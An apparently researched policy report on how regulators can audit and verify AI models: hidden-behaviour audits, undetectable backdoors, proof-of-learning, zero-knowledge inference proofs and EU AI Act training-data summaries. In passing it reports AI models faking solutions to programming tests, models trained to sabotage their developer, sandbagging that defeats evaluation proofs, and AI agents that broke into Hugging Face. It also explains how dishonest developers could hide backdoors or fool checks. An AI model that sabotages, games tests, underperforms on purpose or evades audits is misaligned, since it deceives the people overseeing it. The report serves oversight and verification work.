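White-box tools may perform worse because the agents lack the skill to use them well. One AuditBench model had learned to fake solutions to programming tests, and a sparse autoencoder correctly pointed to competitive programming. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A human specialist might have made better use of the clue.

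AuditBench's most serious omission for a regulator is that it includes no models without hidden behaviours. An auditor of real models must also recognise when a model has none, and AISI's auditors failed badly at this. Anthropic's staff did better in an easier test, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each version, and a researcher then identified all five correctly within two hours.

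The agent's own summaries exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually recognised the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost the evidence by averaging thousands of results. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores. This is encouraging for black-box audits with a human in charge, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide from auditors.

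Many of these studies share authors. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who led the 2025 experiment, also worked on AuditBench, the introspection adapters and the AISI game. The public models partly offset this overlap, because other researchers can repeat the tests and have begun to do so.

### The case for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing can prove that a model has a fault but not that it has none, because auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. They give the example of a model that flatters its users' politics. A black-box auditor can tell the model that the user is a conservative or a liberal and compare the answers. If the answers are the same, the auditor has learned only that those questions caused no problem. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two users. If no classifier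 the auditor tries can tell the users apart, that is much stronger evidence that the model doesn't flatter them, because a model that doesn't distinguish between them has nothing on which to base the flattery. It still isn't proof, because a better classifier might find a difference.

White-box access also helps with attacks. Researchers designed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using the weights of open models, then found that they also worked on the closed ones.

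The best tools in AuditBench included black-box ones, but it measures how often an auditor finds a fault that is certainly there. This is compatible with the main argument of Casper and colleagues, which is about ruling faults out. Black-box testing may be a good way to look for problems and still a poor basis for declaring a model safe. White-box methods cannot yet rule faults out reliably either, as the false alarms in AISI's game demonstrate.

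### Deeper access in confidence

Developers object that an auditor with the weights might leak them. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer can grant deep access without publishing anything, and suggest three kinds of protection:

- **Technical.** The auditor sends an analysis to the developer's servers, which run it on the model and return the results. The auditor can first practise on a mock version of the model.
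- **Physical.** The auditor works with the weights in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site in a similar way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
- **Legal.** Contracts and professional rules punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

None of these is perfect. An auditor who receives enough detailed results could reconstruct some of the weights, so the developer needs a way to challenge particular requests, with someone independent to settle the dispute. Even so, Casper and colleagues persuasively compare auditors with the developer's own staff, who already know its secrets and whom competitors regularly try to hire.

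Anthropic's experiment supports the reply. The company did not publish the model, yet three teams studied its weights and training data and found the hidden aim. In practice, though, a developer can refuse such access. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still described outside access to model internals and training data as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion.

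### Behaviour that no practical inspection can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can sometimes hide a backdoor so well that no efficient inspection will find it, even with complete access. Their proofs concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly builds in a way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it, a service it could then sell to applicants. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong.

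If the bank can only send inputs and read outputs, the company can do this with any model. It adds a hidden check for a digital signature, which computers use to prove who sent a message. The altered digits contain the signature, and only someone with the company's secret key can produce a valid one. Without the key, the bank cannot feasibly find even one application for which the altered model and the honest one give different outputs. This proof doesn't cover a bank that can inspect the weights, where the check might be visible.

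A second proof covers the case where the bank has the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. It chooses numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern, which creates the backdoor. The bank cannot tell that anything is wrong, even if it examines the finished model, the data and the random numbers.

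The second result applies only to a few simple training methods, such as one for networks with a single hidden layer, and not to the way developers train frontier language models. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems, of the kind modern cryptography relies on, are as hard as experts believe, and that inspectors have a realistic amount of computing time.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) removes the limit on training methods and extends the idea to language models, but it requires the developer to obfuscate the finished model, scrambling its workings without changing what it does. A regulator could treat obfuscation as a warning sign, because a developer that wants outsiders to examine its model has little reason to scramble it.

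These proofs are about deliberate deception. Nobody disguises a flaw that results from careless training, so inspecting the weights can still be worthwhile. But a regulator that finds nothing wrong in the weights cannot rule out that a determined and skilful developer has hidden something.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider several defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. The bank could train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but the signature version can survive this. It could add random noise to each application, which works only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes are. The most thorough defence is for the bank to supply the random numbers and verify every step of the training. The public source of random numbers that Zingg and colleagues discuss would help with this if the developer also used it to set the starting weights. But verification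 is much easier when the customer has specified the training method. A frontier developer designs its own, so a regulator would also have to judge whether the developer had designed the method honestly.

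## Proving facts about a model without publishing it

A regulator that cannot rule out a hidden backdoor may still want to verify narrower facts about a closed model, such as whether the version in use is the one evaluators tested. Researchers have developed several ways for a developer to prove such facts while keeping its weights and data secret, at least from the public. The simplest requires almost no computation, but the most rigorous can take dozens of times as long as running the model.

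### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

A hash, or digital fingerprint, works for secret weights as well as for published ones, because nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. A developer can therefore commit itself to a set of weights without showing them to anyone:

1. During pre-release testing, an evaluator watches the developer calculate the hash of the weights under test and gives it to the regulator.
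2. Months later, an inspector calculates the hash of the weights on a server that is answering customers' requests.
3. If the two hashes match, the weights are identical.

Checking the hash takes far less computation than running the model, but a developer that calculates the second hash itself could send the first one again while serving a different model. The regulator therefore needs either an inspector at the server or one of the more elaborate methods below.

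The hash also covers only the weights file, so a developer can change the model's standing instructions or the filters around it without changing the hash. Compressing the weights to save money does change the hash, even if the model behaves almost identically, so a developer would have to register each version it serves.

### Rechecking a sample of the training

Matching hashes don't reveal how the developer made the weights. Auditors of OPEN-1B can check this by repeating its training exactly, but only because Gensyn published everything. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a cheaper check that does not require publication. They designed it for companies that want to prove they trained a stolen model, or to check the work of outside contractors. A regulator could use the same procedure:

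1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals. It also logs its settings, which data it used at each step and a hash of that data.
2. It encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it.
3. The verifier checks that the starting weights look like random numbers of the kind the developer named. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
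4. The verifier chooses some segments, meaning stretches of training between two checkpoints, and repeats them with the logged data.
5. If each result is close enough to the developer's next checkpoint, the verifier accepts the log. The match need not be exact, because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

Unlike Gensyn's exact method, this one lets the developer train at normal speed. The main burden is storing the checkpoints. At two bytes per parameter, a thousand checkpoints of a model the size of Kimi K3 would take up about 5.6 petabytes. The amount of computing the regulator does depends on how many segments it repeats. It needs to see only the data for those segments, so if training passes over the data once, a regulator that repeats 5% of the steps needs about 5% of the data.

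Suppose a developer divides its training into 1,000 segments and falsifies one. A regulator that repeats *n* segments, chosen at random, has an *n* in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. The table shows how the chance of detection rises if the developer falsifies more segments, assuming that repeating a false segment always exposes it.

| Segments repeated, out of 1,000 | 1 falsified | 10 falsified | 50 falsified |
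|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 65% | Over 99% |
| 500 | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Random sampling will probably catch a developer that falsified much of its training, but it can easily miss tampering in a single segment. To have a 95% chance of catching that segment, the regulator would have to repeat 950 segments, almost the whole training run. Jia and colleagues improve on random choice by checking the segments in which the weights changed most, since a crude forgery tends to produce a sudden jump. But a developer that knows this rule can try to keep its false changes small.

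*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) is one of several papers that found weaknesses in the scheme. In one attack, the developer picks starting weights that are supposed to be random but are already close to the final ones. In another, the developer creates training data that pushes the weights in any direction the developer chooses.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) try to block both attacks with a hash. Before training, the developer hashes the entire dataset and uses the result to generate the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one character of the data would completely change the starting weights and the order. The developer therefore has to fix the data before it knows the starting weights, so it can't design the data to suit them.

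Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes much less computation than repeating the training. A language model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. If the developer used the data it logged for a segment, the checkpoint saved immediately afterwards should predict that data better than similar text held back from training. They estimate that, with a 1% sample of the data, their new tests take 1.3% of the computation used for the original training, not counting any needed to repeat suspicious segments.

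Their main experiments used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained in 18 segments. The tests exposed a log stitched together from two training runs, as well as fake checkpoints made by averaging real ones. When the researchers secretly added computer code equal to 5% of one segment's data, the prediction test missed it, because a verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. Repeating that segment's training revealed the addition.

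Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. It therefore cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, two of the main reasons a regulator would ask about training data. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because there is no complete dataset to hash in advance. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train frontier models.

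The verifier also has to see the developer's secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated group of computers that both sides trust, so that only hashes leave it. They would also let the developer hash its documents in a tree, combining the hashes in pairs until one remains. With a million documents, the developer could then prove that a given document was in the dataset by revealing it and about 20 hashes. Proving that a document was absent would be much harder, because a copy with one comma changed has a different hash.

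### Proving that a model produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For a closed model, the statement is that a particular set of secret weights produced a given answer from a given prompt. In the usual arrangement, which *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes, the developer publishes the model's architecture and a commitment to its weights, which, like a hash, ties the developer to those weights. The developer then sends a proof with each answer, and anyone can check it against the prompt, the answer and the commitment.

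To produce the proof, the developer rewrites the model's calculation as a huge set of equations, many of them long sums. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how a technique called sumcheck lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. For a sum of about a billion terms, the verifier sends 30 random challenges, and the developer answers each with a short formula that has to agree with the previous one. If the claimed total is false, the formulas will almost certainly disagree at one of the random points. In practice, software generates the challenges from a hash of everything the developer has sent so far, so the developer can produce the proof alone.

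Producing these proofs is slow, but researchers have extended them to much larger models. The table gives figures from Xia and colleagues and from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, which also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. The systems ran on different hardware and prove slightly different things, so their times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Time to produce a proof on one GPU | Hides the weights? |
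|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so a regulator could have 10,000 such requests checked for about $640. That is cheap enough for spot checks, though few companies would pay it for every answer. The regulator should choose which answers to check after the developer has given them. Otherwise, the developer could use the committed model only for the answers it knew would be checked.

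Neither of the two newer systems is quite what a regulator needs. Solberg says Sable is meant for open-weight models, because about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token of the answer. It also doesn't check the random choices a model normally makes between possible words, and it accepts an answer that the provider has cut short.

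Both systems also replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers, since ordinary computer arithmetic doesn't round consistently enough for an exact proof. In Solberg's test, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A developer would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, or the regulator would be verifying a slightly different model from the one people use.

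In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes that the provider run its model as usual, commit to a record of the calculation, and prove that a random sample of it is correct to within normal rounding. If a share σ of the calculation is wrong, the chance that *k* samples include at least one error is 1 − (1 − σ)^*k*. When half is wrong, 105 samples miss every error about once in 4 × 10³¹ attempts. Song chose such a small chance because a cheating provider could keep generating new proofs until one passed. If only a tenth is wrong, the same protection takes 691 samples.

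At Song's default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation in every answer and still pass. Song argues that this partial cheating saves limited money because the provider has to keep two models running. That argument is reasonable for a customer worried about being overcharged, but less so for a regulator worried about deliberate manipulation. The largest model for which Song gives a full proving time has 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and its proof took 450 seconds.

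*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs even less computation. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, committing to the record of a calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The provider then reveals a small part of the record for the customer to check. This part includes some of the weights, so a closed developer would reveal a little of its model each time.

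### Connecting the proof to the safety tests

Even with a perfect proof, outsiders cannot see what the committed weights are like. *Hollow-LLM Attack* describes how a dishonest developer could commit to weights that do almost no real work and then produce valid proofs for them. A regulator could prevent this by taking the commitment while evaluators are testing the model. Later proofs would then link the public service to the model the evaluators tested.

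A developer can also prove a test result. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure in which the developer commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves how well the committed model did on them. Because the weights are fixed before the questions are chosen, the developer can't train the model on those questions. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a text of 512 tokens.

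Proving facts about a model without publishing it could let a regulator confirm that the model refuses dangerous requests as often as its developer claims. It would be less useful for finding out the worst a model can do, because if the model deliberately underperformed on a test (sandbagging), the proof would correctly confirm its low score.

Proving the training itself takes far more computation. Xia and colleagues report that one system takes two to four minutes to prove a single step of light fine-tuning for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $100 billion.

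### Signatures from secure chips

The secure processors that researchers have used for attested training can also produce a signed record of a model in use. The developer loads the model into a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot easily tamper with. The chip then calculates a hash of the program and weights and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records. If the signature is valid and the hash matches the one from pre-release testing, the regulator has good evidence that the tested model is running, without inspecting the server in person.

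This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, and the weights never leave the developer's computers. But, as with attested training, the regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song lists the manufacturer's master keys, the chip's built-in software and side channels as weak points. A side channel is an indirect leak, such as a change in power use that reveals what a chip is calculating. Anyone who extracted a signing key could produce false records that looked genuine.

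The method also works only on certain chips. Song says it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, so requiring it would rule out some hardware that developers already use. Depending on one manufacturer is also a political problem, because a government might trust a chip company in its own country but not one in a rival country. This limits the method's value for checking an international agreement.

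### Comparing a service with a reference copy

An outsider can sometimes detect a substituted model without the provider's help. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a copy known to be genuine, then compares how often each answer appears in the two sets of responses. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows that a single token per answer can be sufficient, because models asked for something random, such as a number, give some answers much more often than others, and these answers differ from model to model.

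Suppose the genuine model answers "7" to 40% of requests for a random number, and a cheaper substitute does so for 20%. With 200 requests to each, the auditor would expect about 80 sevens from the genuine model and 40 from the substitute, a difference far too large to be chance. If the provider used the substitute for only a tenth of its requests, the auditor would expect 80 sevens from the genuine model and 76 from the provider, a difference that could easily be chance. The auditor would need about 4,800 requests to each for the expected difference to reach even twice the usual random variation. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes such partial substitution as the hard case and the one that makes economic sense, because it saves money while leaving most answers unchanged.

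These tests suit open-weight models that other companies host, because the auditor can download the genuine weights. In *API-TAIL*, the auditor also uses those weights to calculate how likely the genuine model was to write each answer the service returned. *One Token Is Enough* reports an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that a third of the Llama services they audited deviated from the reference weights.

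A deviation doesn't prove fraud, however. *API-TAIL* points out that honest hosts choose different randomness settings, add their own instructions and run different software, usually without documenting any of this. A good test has to allow for these differences, which makes small substitutions harder to detect.

Some tests require a genuine copy of the model, which the auditor of a closed model does not have. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), for example, assumes the auditor can run a reference model locally without limit. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) instead compares a reseller's service with a reference service. If the reference is the developer's own service, this can expose a dishonest reseller of a closed model, but not a dishonest developer.

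A regulator has two ways to fill the gap. It could keep a genuine copy of the closed model in a secure facility, or save the model's answers during pre-release testing and repeat the questions later. The second option is cheap, but a legitimate update would also change the answers. A provider might also recognise the test questions and send them to the genuine model, a trick that *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* considers in resellers. The regulator would have to keep changing its questions and make them look like ordinary traffic, which is difficult if it can only repeat questions it has already asked.

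### What a developer could still hide

None of these methods can prove that a developer has no other model, because they all apply to weights, training runs or services that the regulator already knows about. Even if OpenAI had registered a hash for every model it sold, the list would not have included the research prototype that broke into Hugging Face. To look for undeclared models, a regulator would have to account for the developer's computers and compare their total use with the training and testing the developer had declared.

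They also cannot prove that a developer did no unlogged training on undeclared data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers a developer that trains on privately collected data and then on approved data. Checking the starting weights, as Jia and colleagues do, makes this harder to hide. If the developer continues training after the log ends, the final weights will no longer match the log. But a developer could secretly train a second model on forbidden data, have it write text, and declare only that text as training data for the official model. The log would be accurate, but the regulator would still not know what data the second model was trained on.

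Companies already use hashes routinely, as DoorDash does when it downloads Chinese models. But it is unclear whether any regulator requires closed developers to register a hash, or has used any of the systems for proving training and inference, which are mostly research prototypes. Anthropic's work on FlashProve suggests that at least one closed developer takes such proofs seriously, although its demonstration used Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick. Regulators could begin with the easiest step and require a hash of every model that government evaluators test. Without one, they would have nothing to compare a later inspection or proof with.

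## The EU's training-data summaries and first information requests

The European Union's AI Act requires documents from AI developers, not cryptographic proofs. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand these documents, test the models and fine companies that break the rules. Most of the documents are confidential. The main exception is a public summary of a model's training data. Training data was one of the two subjects on which companies disclosed least in the 2025 transparency index.

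### Which duties apply to which models

The Act sets four basic duties for every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. The company must write technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request, tell firms that build on the model what the model can and cannot do, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish the training-data summary.

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists further duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add other models to the category. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

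A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of these duties. The table combines the Commission's list with the news site Arab48's (2026) account of the exemption.

| Duty | Most models | Free and open-source models | Models with systemic risk, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
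| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Testing the model and reducing its risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protecting the model and its hardware from attack | No | No | Yes |

Open-source developers still have to publish a summary, which makes sense because the weights reveal little about the training data. Their exemption from technical documentation is harder to justify. That documentation has to state how much computing power the training took. Testers cannot get this number from the weights, so an exempt developer can keep it secret. But the number also helps determine whether the model carries systemic risk, in which case the developer is not exempt.

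Open-weight models with restrictive licences generally don't qualify for the exemption. Article 53 of the Act limits it to models whose licences let people access, use, modify and distribute them, and whose developers publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A licence that bans commercial use would not qualify, and Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't either, because it restricts commercial resale. An open-weight model with a permissive licence can qualify even if it doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition of open-source AI.

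The compute threshold may also miss some strong models. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, but Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took only a little over half the threshold amount of compute. Unless the Commission designates such a model, its developer does not have to give the EU a risk assessment or incident reports.

Incident reporting suits closed models better. Developers of models with systemic risk have to report serious incidents immediately, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The developer of a closed model can watch for incidents on its own servers. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' intrusions before making them public, according to a news report on Euronext. A developer that has published its weights can't see what happens on other people's computers, so it may never learn of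 an incident it should report.

### The code of practice

Independent experts wrote a code of practice to turn the Act's general duties into practical steps, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. A third chapter, on safety and security, is for those whose models carry systemic risk. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must prove in another way that it obeys the law.

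OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the EU's code of practice. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has made no commitments on training data under the code. IBM is the only open-weight developer in the 2025 transparency index that signed. The code has therefore done least to bind open-weight developers, whose models the EU could not recall after a mistake.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. It spent that year in discussions that it calls technical compliance dialogues in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and these remain its preferred method. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duties began, so a missing summary is not always a breach.

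### What a summary has to contain

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, published a six-page template for the summaries on 24 July 2025. The opening part identifies the developer and the model and gives the types of training data, such as text or images. The main part lists the data sources, and the last part explains how the developer respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

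| Source | What the developer has to disclose | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The names of the large ones and a description of the rest | The individual works inside them |
| Private datasets | Whether it has licences from rights holders, and for what types of data | The names of the rights holders and the terms |
| Crawled websites | Its crawlers, the dates and the most heavily used sites | Individual pages and most smaller sites |
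| Users' data | Whether it used such data, and from which of its services | The data itself |
| Synthetic data | The AI models that generated it | The generated text |

A public dataset counts as large if it supplies more than 3% of the public data of its type. A developer has to name the top 10% of the web domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each, though smaller companies can name fewer. It reports the total amount of text as one of three broad bands, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

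The EU AI Act limits how much detail training-data summaries must include, to protect trade secrets. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* explains that the summary must be "generally comprehensive" but need not be technically detailed, so a developer doesn't have to list every copyrighted work. The developer can also keep the exact mixture of data secret.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the summary as a way for rights holders to judge whether developers respected the conditions for lawful data mining. A large newspaper could learn from a properly completed summary that a developer had crawled its website, but not which articles it used. The owner of a small blog would probably not learn whether their site had been crawled. Both could use the crawler names listed in the summary to block future visits, which may be its most practical benefit.

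A regulator can use the summary to decide what to ask for in confidence, but not to confirm that the developer trained on the listed sources and no others.

### How researchers grade the summaries

The AI Office has not published a method for judging whether a summary is good enough. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) proposed one in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Two of them work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and the third at Mozilla.

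They broke the template down into 242 checks. For instance, the field for the developer's name and contact details became two checks. Each check covers one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness score.

An evaluator scores each check 1 if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, then multiplies the score by a weight for the question's importance. The researchers average the results for each quality within each part of the document, then combine the parts into two overall percentages with letter grades. They leave out questions that don't apply, such as details of synthetic data for a model trained without any.

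In January 2026 the researchers looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They then searched an index of open-source models and found four. They also graded a similar document that Microsoft had published with Phi-4 but had not labelled as a summary under the Act.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
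| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash, a Polish volunteer project | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Bielik lost points because its summary referred to other papers instead of listing the public datasets. Bria's high score came more easily because it said it had trained only on licensed data, and the template requires little detail about such data. Hugging Face built SmolLM3 on an earlier model but left that model out of the summary. The researchers were not sure whether the law required naming it and took no points off. But if a developer adapts a model that has no summary, the public may never learn what the original developer trained it on.

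Phi-4's document scored 87% for the transparency of its format and metadata but zero for its answers on crawled websites. Instead of answering a question about data collection, it stated that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". But Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, so the EU did not yet require a summary for it.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a Tech Policy Press article, that if small teams could do this work, rich companies could too. This answers any complaint about effort, but it doesn't address large developers' fears of lawsuits or of helping competitors, which are likely to be greater than those of volunteers.

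The method treats optional fields as compulsory to reward developers that fill them in, so a developer could obey the law and still lose points. One researcher scored each summary and another verified the result with the first, so their perfect agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than if they had scored independently. The totals also don't quite match the published component scores. A simple average of Apertus's eight transparency scores is about 95%, not 92.9%. These problems can't explain the gap between Apertus and Phi-4, but they make small differences between summaries unreliable.

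As with the transparency index, a developer that listed plausible but false sources could still earn a good grade.

### From five summaries to 80

Far more developers had published summaries by the time enforcement began. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the situation on 7 August, and the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* is a running list.

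| Count | Found | Graded | Missing, in the lab's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5, including Microsoft's document | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 38 | 20 |
| Latest | 80 | 64 | 46 |

The number of summaries doubled after August, but the lab also identified more models that needed one. The share of those models with a summary was 66% in August and 63% in the latest count, so compliance has hardly changed by this measure. Microsoft accounts for 12 of the 16 summaries still waiting for a grade, several of them for old models.

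Google has 14 of the 46 missing summaries, more than any other company. Some of these gaps may reflect a disagreement about the rules. In August the lab criticised Google for covering a whole family of models with one document, which made it hard to tell what data each model was trained on. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently not for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The lab acknowledged that one summary might legally cover both if Luna was the basis for Sol. It also found no summary for gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI published just after the duty began.

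The list of models with missing summaries also includes four from IBM and two from Writer, the two highest scorers in the 2025 transparency index. IBM described its training data fully for the index, so secrecy is an unlikely explanation. It may have published the facts in another format, or in a place the lab didn't look. The lab calls its list preliminary and asks readers to report any summaries it has overlooked.

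Summaries are hard to find because the Act does not fix a place for them. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz suggest in their *Recommendations* (2026) that the AI Office host them all on one website. This would cost little, and anyone could then see whether a summary was missing or just badly placed.

On 7 August, the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have since published theirs. The Commission sent its first information requests later in August, including to Chinese companies, which may have encouraged the three to publish. Kimi K3 appears on neither the lab's list of published summaries nor its list of missing ones, so the true number missing is probably higher than 46.

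### Comparing summaries by kind of release

In August, Anthropic's summaries for its closed models and Mistral's for its open-weight ones had much in common. Both companies wrote a separate document for each model, which the lab preferred to Google's approach, and both put them on pages that the researchers found almost by accident. Neither named the websites it had crawled, even though the template has a field for them. Anthropic used vague wording such as "some data was collected up to" a given date. Mistral did not identify its crawlers, so website owners could not tell which ones to block.

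The Swiss AI Initiative, which makes the open-data model Apertus, published its summary next to the model on Hugging Face. It filled in every field, noted which sections didn't apply, and earned full marks for transparency in six of the eight parts. The summary's main fault was irrelevant extra detail. Outsiders can also check the summary against Apertus's training data, which they can't do for Anthropic's or Mistral's models.

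The lab does not sort its grades by kind of release, but the next table does so for some of the best-known models.

| Release | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-data | Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Open-data | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Open-data in part | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Open-weight | Google's Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| Open-weight | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
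| Open-weight | Meta's Muse Glimmer | C | D+ |
| Open-weight | DeepSeek V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Closed | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Closed | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Closed | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Closed | Meta's Muse Spark | C | D+ |

The open-data developers wrote the best summaries, while those from the open-weight and closed developers were about equally poor. Islam and Zaman found a similar gap between open-weight and open-source models in their study of pretraining.

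The most useful comparison is between Meta's Muse Spark, which is available only as a service, and Muse Glimmer, whose weights Meta published. Their summaries received the same grades. Google's Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also received the same grades as each other, but this is weaker evidence because Google had been using one document for both families. Companies apparently decide what to say about their data separately from whether to publish their weights.

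Open-data developers may do better for reasons other than openness. Of the 64 graded summaries, 13 earned at least B+ for transparency. None of the 13 came from a frontier company, and most came from small companies, public bodies or volunteer projects, which have fewer commercial secrets to protect. Openness could still contribute, because a developer that publishes its data has already accepted the legal risk of admitting what it used and has little to gain from a vague summary.

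### What the Commission can do now

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the EU's postponement of other parts of the Act did not affect these powers.

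Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model when the developer's answers are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means. OpenAI could set the terms on which METR and Redwood examined its records, but it could not lawfully refuse such a request from the Commission.

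The Commission's power to demand access to models matters mainly for closed ones, since it can download the others. Its power to demand information about training data matters for both closed and open-weight models. A recall would work only against a closed model. A fine could still hurt an open-weight developer, though the Commission might struggle to collect from a company with little business in Europe.

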